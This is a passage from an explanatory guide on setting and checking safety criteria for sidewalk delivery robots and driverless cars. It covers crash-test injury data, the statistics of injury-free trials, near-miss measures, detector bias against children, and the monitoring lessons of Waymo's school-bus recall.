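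Two gates can also conflict. If someone stands in front of a robot that is halfway across a street, it has to stop for the person and also get out of the traffic. The criteria should specify which comes first. Here the robot should stop, then call a human for help.

Sometimes it is acceptable for a cautious robot to leave part of its task undone. When Memmesheimer and colleagues tested the litter robot in a Munich park, it left behind 7 of the 23 pieces of litter they had put out, mostly because it kept away from people. If the robot had needed to collect a minimum amount of litter to pass, the engineers might have made it less careful. It is better to send the robot back when the park is empty.

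### Where physical limits come from

Some collisions will happen even if the robot brakes perfectly, because people can step out in front of it within its stopping distance. The criteria should also limit how hard the robot can hit them. These limits could come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, which restricts the robot's speed to keep the force of an impact below a pain threshold.

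Testers can measure this force by driving a robot into an instrument that gives way like human tissue. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested the park robot this way at 0.3 m/s, using four instruments of different stiffness to represent different parts of the body. They noted that the robot drove faster under remote control than by itself, and that its impact force then exceeded the acceptable limit. A criterion that covered only self-driving would not have revealed this excessive force. Delivery companies also use remote operators, so every limit on speed or force should apply both when a robot drives itself and when a person controls it remotely.

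Factory safety limits don't fit children well. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, note that most earlier crash tests used robot arms and looked at the upper bodies of adult workers. At a Swiss car-testing centre, they crashed a small mobility robot into two dummies, one representing a 15 kg child aged three to five and the other an 81.5 kg man. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a third dummy riding on it.

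| Speed at impact | Child's head, 133 kg robot | Child's chest, 60 kg robot | Man's shin, 133 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s (3.6 km/h) | Very low head injury score | No significant risk of serious injury | 8% chance of a fracture |
| 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) | Very low head injury score | No significant risk of serious injury | 15% chance of a fracture |
| 3.1 m/s (11.1 km/h) | 14% chance of serious injury | 32% chance of serious injury | 33% chance of a fracture |

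At the highest speed, the 133 kg robot had a 51% chance of seriously injuring the child's chest. Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s, or using absorbent materials, can bring the risk of serious impact injuries below 5%. That figure leaves out shin fractures, because the injury scale they used classes them as moderate. Bystanders might still consider a 15% risk of a broken shin high.

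Impact speed depends on how fast the robot and the person approach each other, so it can reach 3.1 m/s even though few sidewalk robots travel that fast. If a child runs at 1.5 m/s towards the invented robot, which travels at 1.7 m/s (6 km/h), they meet at 3.2 m/s, slightly above the highest speed in the table. To keep the impact below 1.5 m/s, the robot would have to stop before the running child reached it. If the child were walking at 1.1 m/s, the robot could still be moving at just under 0.4 m/s. A speed limit of 6 km/h is therefore not enough to keep a child safe, and the robot has to slow down when children are near.

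Speed and material matter more for a child's head than the robot's weight does. In a simple collision model, the severity depends partly on the effective mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the head:

effective mass = (robot × head) ÷ (robot + head).

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg, so the effective mass in a collision is 2.4 kg with a 20 kg robot and only 2.7 kg with a 200 kg robot. In simulations, Paez-Granados and Billard also found that the risk to a child's head hardly depended on the robot's mass above 20 kg. Los Angeles limits robots to 45 kg and Washington to 41 kg, which probably does little to protect a child's head, though lower mass did reduce the risk to the chest. Covering the robot in rubber cut the simulated head injury score by up to 93% compared with nylon.

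Even a slow impact can be dangerous if the person falls. In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The same was true in one of the adult male dummy's three falls. The robot's speed made little difference. These are worst cases because dummies can't put out their hands or recover their balance, but a frail person may not be able to either. Limiting impact force therefore doesn't remove the need to avoid contact.

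These results come from 19 impacts with one child dummy and one male adult dummy. The child's injury probabilities are scaled from adult data, because there is little data on children. Paez-Granados and Billard also report that people over 70 have a 1.7 to 1.9 times higher risk of fracture. The figures are good enough to rule out a hard-shelled robot that drives fast among children, but a city shouldn't treat 1.5 m/s as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

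### Five criteria for the delivery robot

The invented city could write the following criteria and treat each as a gate. The numbers are illustrations that a real city would have to justify.

| People protected | Quantity and limit | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who step out | Contact in no more than 1 encounter in 400 | Child dummy crosses 2 m ahead; full load, top speed, day and night, dry and wet | 1,200 filmed runs without a contact |
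| People the robot can't avoid hitting | Head injury score of no more than 250 | Child dummy's head meets the front, back and corners at 3.2 m/s | Crash-laboratory report on the model that will go into service |
| Wheelchair users | At least 90 cm of clear width within 10 seconds of their arrival | Every kerb ramp on the route, with and without a network connection | Timed trials with wheelchair users |
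| Cyclists, drivers and bus passengers the robot never touches | Robot leaves the traffic lane at least 2 seconds before anyone would reach it, and never enters on red | Bicycle at 20 km/h and bus at 50 km/h; the most confusing junctions, after dark | Video and speed measurements from trials on closed roads |
| Someone the robot has just hit | No movement until a human has checked the cameras and released it | Dummy beside the robot and partly under it; self-driving and remote control | 100 staged contacts |

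The limit of 250 for the head injury score shows how the rules about tolerable risk can be used together. The score is calculated from the head's acceleration over 15 milliseconds. Paez-Granados and Billard suggest a limit of 500, as for playground surfaces, and their nylon-fronted robot scored 549 at 3.1 m/s. If rubber can reduce that score by close to 93%, a score of 500 is not as low as reasonably practicable, and the city can ask for a limit of 250.

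The criterion for cyclists, drivers and bus passengers covers braking for the robot rather than contact with it, because a passenger can fall when a bus brakes, even if the robot touches nothing. If the robot takes 3 seconds to clear the lane, it needs 5 seconds in all with a 2-second margin. In that time a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 28 metres and a bus at 50 km/h covers 69 metres. A robot whose sensors reach only 40 metres can't meet the criterion on that street without a traffic signal, so if there isn't one, the operator would have to find another route.

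The company also has to explain why its evidence supports the claim. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, argue that developers of automated vehicles can no longer just collect test results, and need a coherent argument connecting them to a claim in a particular context. Here, the claim is that the robot stops for children on the city's sidewalks, and the evidence is 1,200 runs with a dummy in a yard. The company has to explain why the dummy is a fair substitute for a child who may crouch, turn back or wear a costume. If it can't, it should add those cases to the test.

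The company also shouldn't know every detail of the test in advance. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that it will be hard to measure how a car handles new situations with any predetermined driving test. The city could publish the criteria and the limits, but let its own tester choose the dummy's clothes, starting point and direction on the day. Otherwise the engineers could, without meaning to cheat, build a robot that stops reliably only for one particular dummy in a red coat.

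## How to test whether harm is rare enough

The invented city's robot made 1,000 trips without injuring anyone. A robot that injures someone on one trip in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of completing that many trips without an injury. If the planned fleet had that injury rate, it would injure one person a day. To rule out that rate, the city needs a longer trial or a different kind of evidence.

### What a trial without injuries proves

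Suppose the robot injures somebody on a share *p* of its trips, and each trip is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trips without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with an injury-free trial is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that rate is

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By the rule of three, 1,000 trips without an injury give a 95% upper bound of about 3 injuries per 1,000 trips. Over the fleet's 365,000 trips a year, that would be up to about 1,095 injuries. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that.

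The same formula gives the length of trial needed to test a given limit. Betschinske and colleagues find it in ISO 21448, where the required amount of driving is −ln(α) divided by the tolerable rate. Here α is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck, which is 5% for 95% confidence.

| Injury rate to rule out | Injury-free trips for 67% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
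| 1 per 1,000 trips | 1,100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 per 100,000 trips | 110,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 per 800,000 trips | 890,000 | 2.4 million | 3.7 million |

The whole fleet of 50 robots would need ten months to show, at 95% confidence, that it injures fewer than one person per 100,000 trips. The city would therefore have to deploy every robot before it knew whether the fleet was safe enough to deploy. Testing against the limit in the last row, which the city derived from bicycle couriers, would take more than six and a half years. ISO's example uses 67% confidence, which requires much less driving but lets a system at the limit pass one time in three.

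A test that allows no injuries also fails many robots that meet the limit of one injury per 100,000 trips. A robot twice as safe as that limit has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trips without an injury. If the city allows one injury, the trial grows to about 474,000 trips, and the same robot's chance of passing rises only to 32%.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trips are independent, that the injury rate stays the same, that someone records every injury, and that the city fixed the length of the trial in advance. Any of these assumptions can easily fail.

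If the robot drove the same 20 routes 50 times each, it met many different people but only 20 sets of junctions, kerbs and bus shelters. For a danger that depends on the route, such as a confusing traffic light, the city has 20 observations instead of 1,000. Up to 14% of the city's other routes could have such a danger, even if the company chose the 20 at random. Fifty robots with the same software can also make the same mistake on the same evening.

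The injury rate can change with the seasons and the software. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. If the company updates its robots every month, the fleet will never collect ten months of evidence about one version.

Unreported injuries weaken the result. If the operator hears about only half of all injuries, a trial with no reported injuries gives a bound of 6 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*.

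A company may also be tempted to start again after an injury. A robot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one injury-free trial, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Extending a failed trial causes a similar problem. Sequential tests let testers check the results as they come in, but they don't necessarily reduce the driving needed. Betschinske and colleagues calculated that, at 99% confidence, one common version could finish sooner than the zero-event test only if it failed good systems more than 92% of the time.

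### Near misses as a substitute for injuries

Near misses and minor contacts happen often enough to measure. In the invented city, an observer found that 15 of the 1,000 trips broke a safety limit. That is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 2.5%, or 3,000 to 9,000 unsafe trips a year for the fleet.

The city still needs to know what fraction of unsafe trips lead to an injury. If it is one in 1,000, the fleet would injure 3 to 9 people a year. If it is one in 100, the fleet would injure 30 to 90. Uncertainty about this fraction can therefore matter more than the small size of the trial.

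Some of the best data on how warning signs relate to harm come from human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking data from Google's Android Auto with police crash records from California and Virginia. In both states, stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. At one freeway merge near San Francisco, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway, and there were over 80 crashes in ten years.

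But the link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California than in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.02 compared with 0.23. If the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, twice as much hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1% more in California. A city therefore can't safely use a conversion rate from somewhere else. The data also come from comparing places, so they don't show that a robot with half as many near misses will injure half as many people.

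Hard braking would be a particularly bad measure for comparing robots, because a robot that fails to brake for people would score well. Uber's test car, which delayed braking for a second, would have looked better than a car that braked in time. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that a good substitute for counting crashes should meet. It should have similar causes to the crashes, and it should rise and fall with them. The reasons a robot brushes people's sleeves in a crowd may be quite different from the reasons one drives into a bike lane.

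Other measures use time. Time-to-collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a robot travels at 1.7 m/s towards a man standing 3.4 metres away, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another entering it. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how analysts can calculate both from roadside cameras and laser scanners, and notes that their validity depends on the scenario.

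Time-to-collision works badly for pedestrians, who can stop or turn at once. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on simulated accidents. Time-to-collision identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical. Time-to-accident identified 97%, but more than nine in ten of its warnings were false. The older measure that performed best overall identified 28%, and the paper's new measure, which allows for sudden changes of direction, identified 45% with few false warnings. These percentages depend on the labels, because there is no agreed definition of a critical pedestrian, but a city that relied on time-to-collision alone could miss most of the danger to pedestrians.

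Fixed cameras or human observers are better sources of data on near misses than the robot's own log. A robot that doesn't detect a child can't record how close it came to her, so its log will omit some of the worst near misses.

Engineers can also use extreme value analysis, which estimates the rate of collisions from the closest near misses, much as hydrologists estimate a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. Betschinske and colleagues report that earlier researchers got results consistent with traffic statistics from far less driving than a zero-event test needs, but that the results depended heavily on the choice of near-miss measure. The method also assumes that a collision is an extreme version of a near miss, which isn't always true. For example, a robot that can't see clean glass may keep a comfortable distance from everything else and still drive into a glass bus shelter,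 a collision that its earlier near misses wouldn't predict.

### Staged encounters and simulation

Testers can avoid waiting for rare injuries by splitting the injury rate into parts. The city did this to calculate that its robot may touch a child-sized dummy in at most one encounter in 400. That limit relied on an estimate that somebody steps out close in front of a robot once in 200 trips.

If observers got this estimate from 1,000 trips, they saw only five such encounters. The 95% upper bound is then about 10.5 per 1,000 trips, roughly twice the estimate. To allow for this, the city should roughly halve the limit, to about one contact in 840, which raises the required number of runs without a contact from 1,200 to about 2,500. With 95% confidence in each of the two steps, the city is guaranteed only 90% confidence in the combined result, because the chances of error can add up. The estimate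 that one contact in ten causes an injury adds further uncertainty.

Simulation can produce rare encounters on demand. Suppose a child runs out in front of a robot once in 10,000 trips. Testers who simulated 10,000 ordinary trips would see about one such encounter and learn very little. They could instead make a child run out in half of the simulated trips, but the collision rate in the simulation would then be far higher than on real streets.

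Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated trip a weight: its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. For a trip with a child, the weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If the robot hits a child in 50 of the 10,000 simulated trips, the estimated collision rate is

50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001,

or one per million trips. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times.

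The weights can't correct wrong assumptions about the real world. If children run out three times as often as the testers think, the true rate is three times their estimate. And if the simulation contains no clean glass, no number of runs will reveal that the robot can't see it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed simulation, test tracks, staged scenarios and several other ways to shorten road trials for cars, and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

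### The University of Michigan's driving tests

Researchers at the University of Michigan combined staged encounters with importance sampling in a pair of tests for driverless cars (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). An outside examiner can run both tests without knowing how the car's software works, which would suit a city that doesn't want to depend on the company's own evidence.

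The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for people. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, called it the "Driver Licensing Test". The test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. For that skill, the testers vary how far away the pedestrian is when she starts to cross and how fast she walks. They then calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid her.

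The test excludes trivial cases, where gentle braking of less than 0.33 m/s² is enough, and cases that need more than 7.06 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road. Its cases come from the range in between, with more of them at the difficult end. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

A car that passes every case gets a certificate for the skill with a stated confidence, here 95%. This confidence relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones. If the car stops for a pedestrian at 12 metres, for example, it should stop for one at 12.5 metres. The testers assume less similarity between difficult cases, so they need more of them. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that the behaviour of automated systems doesn't always change smoothly between neighbouring cases. The 95% is therefore less reliable than the 95% from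 a random sample of trips.

The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated town among simulated human drivers, who sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers adjusted how often they do this until the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00 in Michigan.

At each moment, the simulation then identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. For each manoeuvre that vehicle might make, it multiplies the manoeuvre's probability by the probability that a crash would follow. It makes the dangerous manoeuvres much more frequent and leaves the other vehicles to drive normally. Each lap gets a weight, as in the example with the child, except that the simulation multiplies together the ratios for every moment of the lap.

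Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 skills, across 783 cases. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
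| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 71% | Fail |
| Another vehicle turns left in front of the car | 56% | Fail |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 3% | Fail |

The first two rows differ sharply even though the car normally drove at only 18 km/h in both situations. A combined collision rate for pedestrians would have been 31%, which describes neither situation. The result also resembles Uber's crash in Tempe.

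Even the perfect result at the crosswalk included some close calls. In 6 of the 150 runs, the car entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after she left it, while in most of the others it waited several seconds. A test that recorded only collisions would have missed this difference.

In the second test, the program drove about 3,500 laps and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. All the crash types the researchers report are between vehicles, so the rate does not measure danger to pedestrians. The test also revealed faults that nobody had thought to look for. In one, the car got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged into it at a particular position. The developers fixed that fault after the researchers reported it.

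The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of everyone around it, so the car's collisions with pedestrians resulted from poor driving decisions rather than missed detections. With real sensors, it might also have failed to detect some pedestrians.

On a real track, a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, five of them with a child-sized dummy crossing away from a crosswalk. The dummy stood on a low platform that a car can drive over without damage. The researchers ran these cases to show that the test works with real cars. Passing five cases is weak evidence of safety, because a car that hit the dummy 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all five.

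### Who should stand in for the public

Testing with only a dummy of an average adult doesn't represent the public well. The best-documented problem is that detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found this in all 24 of the leading detection methods he tested. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found the same in eight newer detectors, whose miss rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Overall differences by gender and skin tone were small, at 1.2 and 0.4 points, but the detectors missed women more often than men at night.

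Posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied almost 195,000 pedestrians in photographs from European cities. Detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together or were seen from the side, and hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. A person about to step off the kerb from behind a parked car may be side-on to the camera, with their legs together and hidden, so the dummy should sometimes be placed the same way.

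These results come from research programs tested on single photographs, so they aren't the miss rates of robots in service. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran their detectors at the same confidence setting, and one missed 8% of people while another missed 44%. A robot also takes many pictures a second and may have a laser scanner. If a camera missed a child in 40% of pictures and each miss were independent, it would miss her in ten pictures in a row only once in 10,000 times. But whatever hides her in one picture, such as a parked car, will often hide her in the next.

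There is good evidence that engineers can teach robots to detect wheelchair users. *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that distinguished between people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. *DROW* (2016) describes a laser-based detector that worked well for wheelchairs but often confused walking frames with them, probably because its training data contained too few walking frames. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) provides outdoor images of volunteers using wheelchairs, canes and walkers, which testers could use to check a robot's camera before staging an encounter.

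A company that never included wheelchairs in its training data can't rely on any of this work. In *Comments on research ideas to support nationwide automated vehicle deployment*, the American disability rights group DREDF calls for immediate research on how disabled pedestrians interact with driverless vehicles. Until more of that research exists, a city should test robots with an occupied wheelchair, an empty one, and one that somebody is pushing.

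Detecting a person with a white cane may be easier than predicting what she will do next. *Text to Blind Motion* (2024) presents recordings of blind and low-vision pedestrians outdoors, and reports that current AI models of human movement perform poorly on them. Testers should make the dummy pause, change direction and sweep its cane across the robot's path, because a dummy on rails that crosses in a straight line at a steady speed won't reveal this problem.

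The detection studies don't have a separate category for people lying on the ground. Warehouse testers already use a horizontal cylinder to represent a person lying down. A sidewalk test should include a dummy lying across the path, because someone who has fallen can't step aside.

Dividing a fixed number of runs among more kinds of people and conditions leaves less evidence about each. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes checking pedestrian detection separately at night, in glare, in crowds, behind vehicles and for small or distant people. Suppose the city divides its 1,200 runs with the child dummy equally between day and night, and between dry and wet paving. Each combination gets 300 runs, and 300 runs without a contact show only that the rate is below 1 in 100. To show that the rate on wet nights is below the limit of 1 in 400, the city needs 1,200 runs without a contact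 in those conditions. It might reasonably start with the combinations that look most dangerous.

### Signs of a test that flatters the robot

A buyer can often spot an easy test without knowing much statistics. These are some of the signs:

- The robot drives more slowly than it will in service, or carries no load.
- An employee in a high-visibility vest walks beside it. Passers-by may keep away from him, and therefore from the robot.
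- The testers discard runs in which a remote operator stepped in. If the operator prevented a collision, the run should count against the software.
- The software receives people's positions instead of having to detect them. This is reasonable in research on driving decisions, but not in a final acceptance test.
- The detection score treats every missed person alike. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a score that falls to zero if the system misses somebody it would probably kill.
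- The report gives the number of successful runs but not the number attempted.

A test is also suspect if no robot has ever failed it. The city can check the test by covering one of the robot's sensors, or by asking the company to load an older version of the software, and then running the test again. If the impaired robot passes too, the test probably isn't hard enough to show that the normal one is safe.

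## What to watch after the robot is accepted

An acceptance test covers one version of the software, on certain streets, among people who have mostly never encountered the robot. All three can change while the permit stays the same.

### Why approval goes stale

Suppose the invented city's robot passes its 1,200 runs with the child dummy in March, and the company updates the software in April. Even if the update has nothing to do with children, a change in how the software predicts movement could affect when the robot brakes for them. Moving the robot to a new district can also affect its safety, since a robot that recognizes ordinary traffic lights well may never have encountered a tram signal.

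A larger fleet causes more harm even if each robot is as safe as before. At the injury rate the city tolerates, 50 robots would injure one person every 2.2 years, but 500 would injure one every 80 days, which the city may not want to accept. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488, its whole fleet, in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It reportedly plans to have 20,000.

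People may also change their behaviour. Pedestrians who learn that the robot always stops might step out closer in front of it. When the city set its limit of one contact in 400 encounters, it assumed that somebody steps out once in 200 trips. If somebody steps out once in 100 trips instead, the robot will injure twice as many people and still pass the original test. Other pedestrians may learn to keep their distance, so the city has to count the encounters again to know which effect is larger.

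### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were in its way, and moved. A retest limited to the predictions could easily have missed this, because the danger came from combining the new predictions with the older feature.

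Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. When it filed the recall on 10 December, it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Outsiders found the problem differently. Media reports led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open its investigation in October, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A video from Atlanta also prompted the Austin school district to search its own bus camera footage. Bus drivers had not reported any of the passes, the district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least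 20 times*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one Austin case, which may have happened before then, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

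The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, and NHTSA's query is not a finding that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened the query almost 51 weeks after that. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, 60% would have come after it, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

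In November 2025 the Austin district had documented 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. By mid-January it had documented 24. If the additional five were all new, they happened in about five school weeks. The old rate would have produced seven or eight in that time, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Waymo now says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that count is complete, it is strong evidence that something improved, because even one citation a week would have produced about 20 by November. It is also compatible with NHTSA's statement, since most of the later incidents may have happened before March. But the count leaves out passes that nobody ticketed, and it doesn't show whether the cars got better at stopping or met fewer buses.

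### What test had the fix passed?

In its recall filing, Waymo wrote only that it installed the fix after "successful validation." It didn't describe the test, give the number of bus encounters or state what result would have counted as failure. NHTSA asked for those details in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including the values of all the criteria Waymo used.

Waymo also held a session with real buses in early December, after the fix. The Austin district lent it a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. Waymo has described its work with the district as data collection, so the session may never have had a pass mark. It would have been a weak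 test anyway, because if each car met a bus every five minutes, there were 96 encounters, and even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 32.

A later incident shows why the test also had to include Waymo's staff. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. This failure differed from the one in the recall. The repaired software could have passed every test that left out the assistant and still driven on after the wrong answer.

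A better acceptance test would put real buses on a closed road, with the car approaching from ahead, from behind and from a side street. Other vehicles would drive past the bus, and a remote assistant would sometimes give the wrong answer on purpose. The car would pass only if it stayed still until the bus's stop arm folded in. Waymo could then install the software in a few cars and require a set number of correct stops before installing it in the rest.

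Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 194 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week was 0.8% of that. If its cars made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they passed buses illegally more often than the average driver. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number this comparison needs. Even with that number, the average driver is a poor benchmark, because a machine could follow this simple rule every time.

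### A monitoring plan for the invented city

The city should first decide what the company has to log. NHTSA's letter to Waymo is a good model. For each incident, NHTSA asked for the software version, the time and place, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and when the car requested remote help. It asked separately whether the car detected a collision and whether anyone verified one. For incidents without a crash, it asked for video from 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after.

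The company should also log deliveries, miles and road crossings on uneventful trips, so that the city can calculate rates.

Next, the city decides who reports. The company could report any injury within a day and any contact with a person within a week, but it shouldn't be the only source. Bus operators, hospitals and residents should be able to report incidents directly to the city, and an observer could spend a day each month at the busiest crossing. Austin had cameras on all 519 of its buses but learned of the problem only when somebody looked at the footage.

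Then the city sets the triggers, before the robots arrive:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| New software that affects detection, prediction or movement | Old software stays on the streets | New software passes every safety gate again |
| Four contacts with people in three months | Top speed falls from 6 to 3 km/h | Company finds the cause and passes a test of it |
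| A robot enters a road on red, or moves after hitting someone | No robot with that software crosses roads | New acceptance test that includes the same situation |
| A serious injury | Whole fleet stops | Independent review, then a new acceptance test |
| New district, or twice as many robots | No expansion yet | New route survey and a new decision on tolerable risk |

Repeating the 1,200 runs with the child dummy takes 20 hours, which is reasonable for a major update. A company that releases software every week would have to combine several updates into one release or use simulation to decide which updates to test in the yard.

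The trigger of four contacts is based on the city's injury limit, which equals ten contacts per 800,000 deliveries. The fleet makes about 91,000 deliveries in three months, so a fleet exactly at the limit would average 1.1 contacts in that time and reach four by chance only about 3% of the time. A fleet four times as dangerous would reach four about 67% of the time, so the trigger would miss it about a third of the time. A trigger of three contacts would catch dangerous fleets more often, but it would also slow down acceptable fleets more often.

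A suspension can apply to only part of a service. In one 2026 recall, according to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits until it had a permanent remedy. In another, it restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter construction zones. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after three drove into closed construction zones and another tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

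The Austin district also asked for a limited suspension. It wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. The two sides could have settled this much more easily before the first violation, for example by agreeing that three illegal passes in a month would end driving near bus stops during those hours.

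### Did slowing down near bus shelters work?

After one of its robots drove through a Chicago bus shelter, Serve Robotics slowed its robots near shelters. The change sounds sensible, but a few months without another crash would be weak evidence that it worked.

Suppose the robots had passed shelters 90,000 times before that crash, at 500 passes a day. If the change had no effect, they would still have about a 37% chance of completing another 90,000 passes without a crash. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below one in 90,000, they would need about 270,000 passes without a crash, which would take 18 months.

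Staged tests would give an answer sooner. Testers can first check the speed logs to see whether the robots slow down at every shelter. They can then drive a robot towards a clean pane of glass at the old and new speeds. The glass may survive a slower impact, but a robot whose sensors can't detect glass will still hit it. The city should also check whether slower robots get in the way of people waiting for a bus.

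### What an outsider can calculate

The federal regulator NHTSA requires companies to report driverless cars' crashes under its Standing General Order. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, reporting minor injuries, and filed the required report five days later. But crash reports don't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, so an outsider could study every report and never learn about the problem.

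American employers keep records of work injuries and hours worked. Where these are public, an outsider can calculate a warehouse's injury rate but usually can't tell how many of the injuries involved a robot. A visiting lorry driver's injury normally belongs in his own employer's records, so the warehouse's rate can omit injuries to some of the people least familiar with the robots.

| Record | What an outsider can calculate | What is missing |
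|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Injury crashes per mile, if the company publishes its mileage | Near misses and violations without a crash |
| US workplace injury records | Injuries per hour worked | Robot hours, and often the robot's role |
| Los Angeles permit reports | Collisions with "traffic or property" per delivery, if the city releases the reports | Possibly collisions with pedestrians |
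| Washington permit reports | Number of reported injuries, if the city releases them | Miles or deliveries, which the published summary doesn't require |
| Chicago pilot reports | "Safety incidents" per sidewalk mile, from press accounts | A separate count of injured pedestrians |

Cities could fix much of this with a common form for reporting miles, deliveries, injuries to people outside the robot, and contacts that caused no injury. Researchers could then compare Los Angeles with Chicago, after adjusting for how crowded their sidewalks are.

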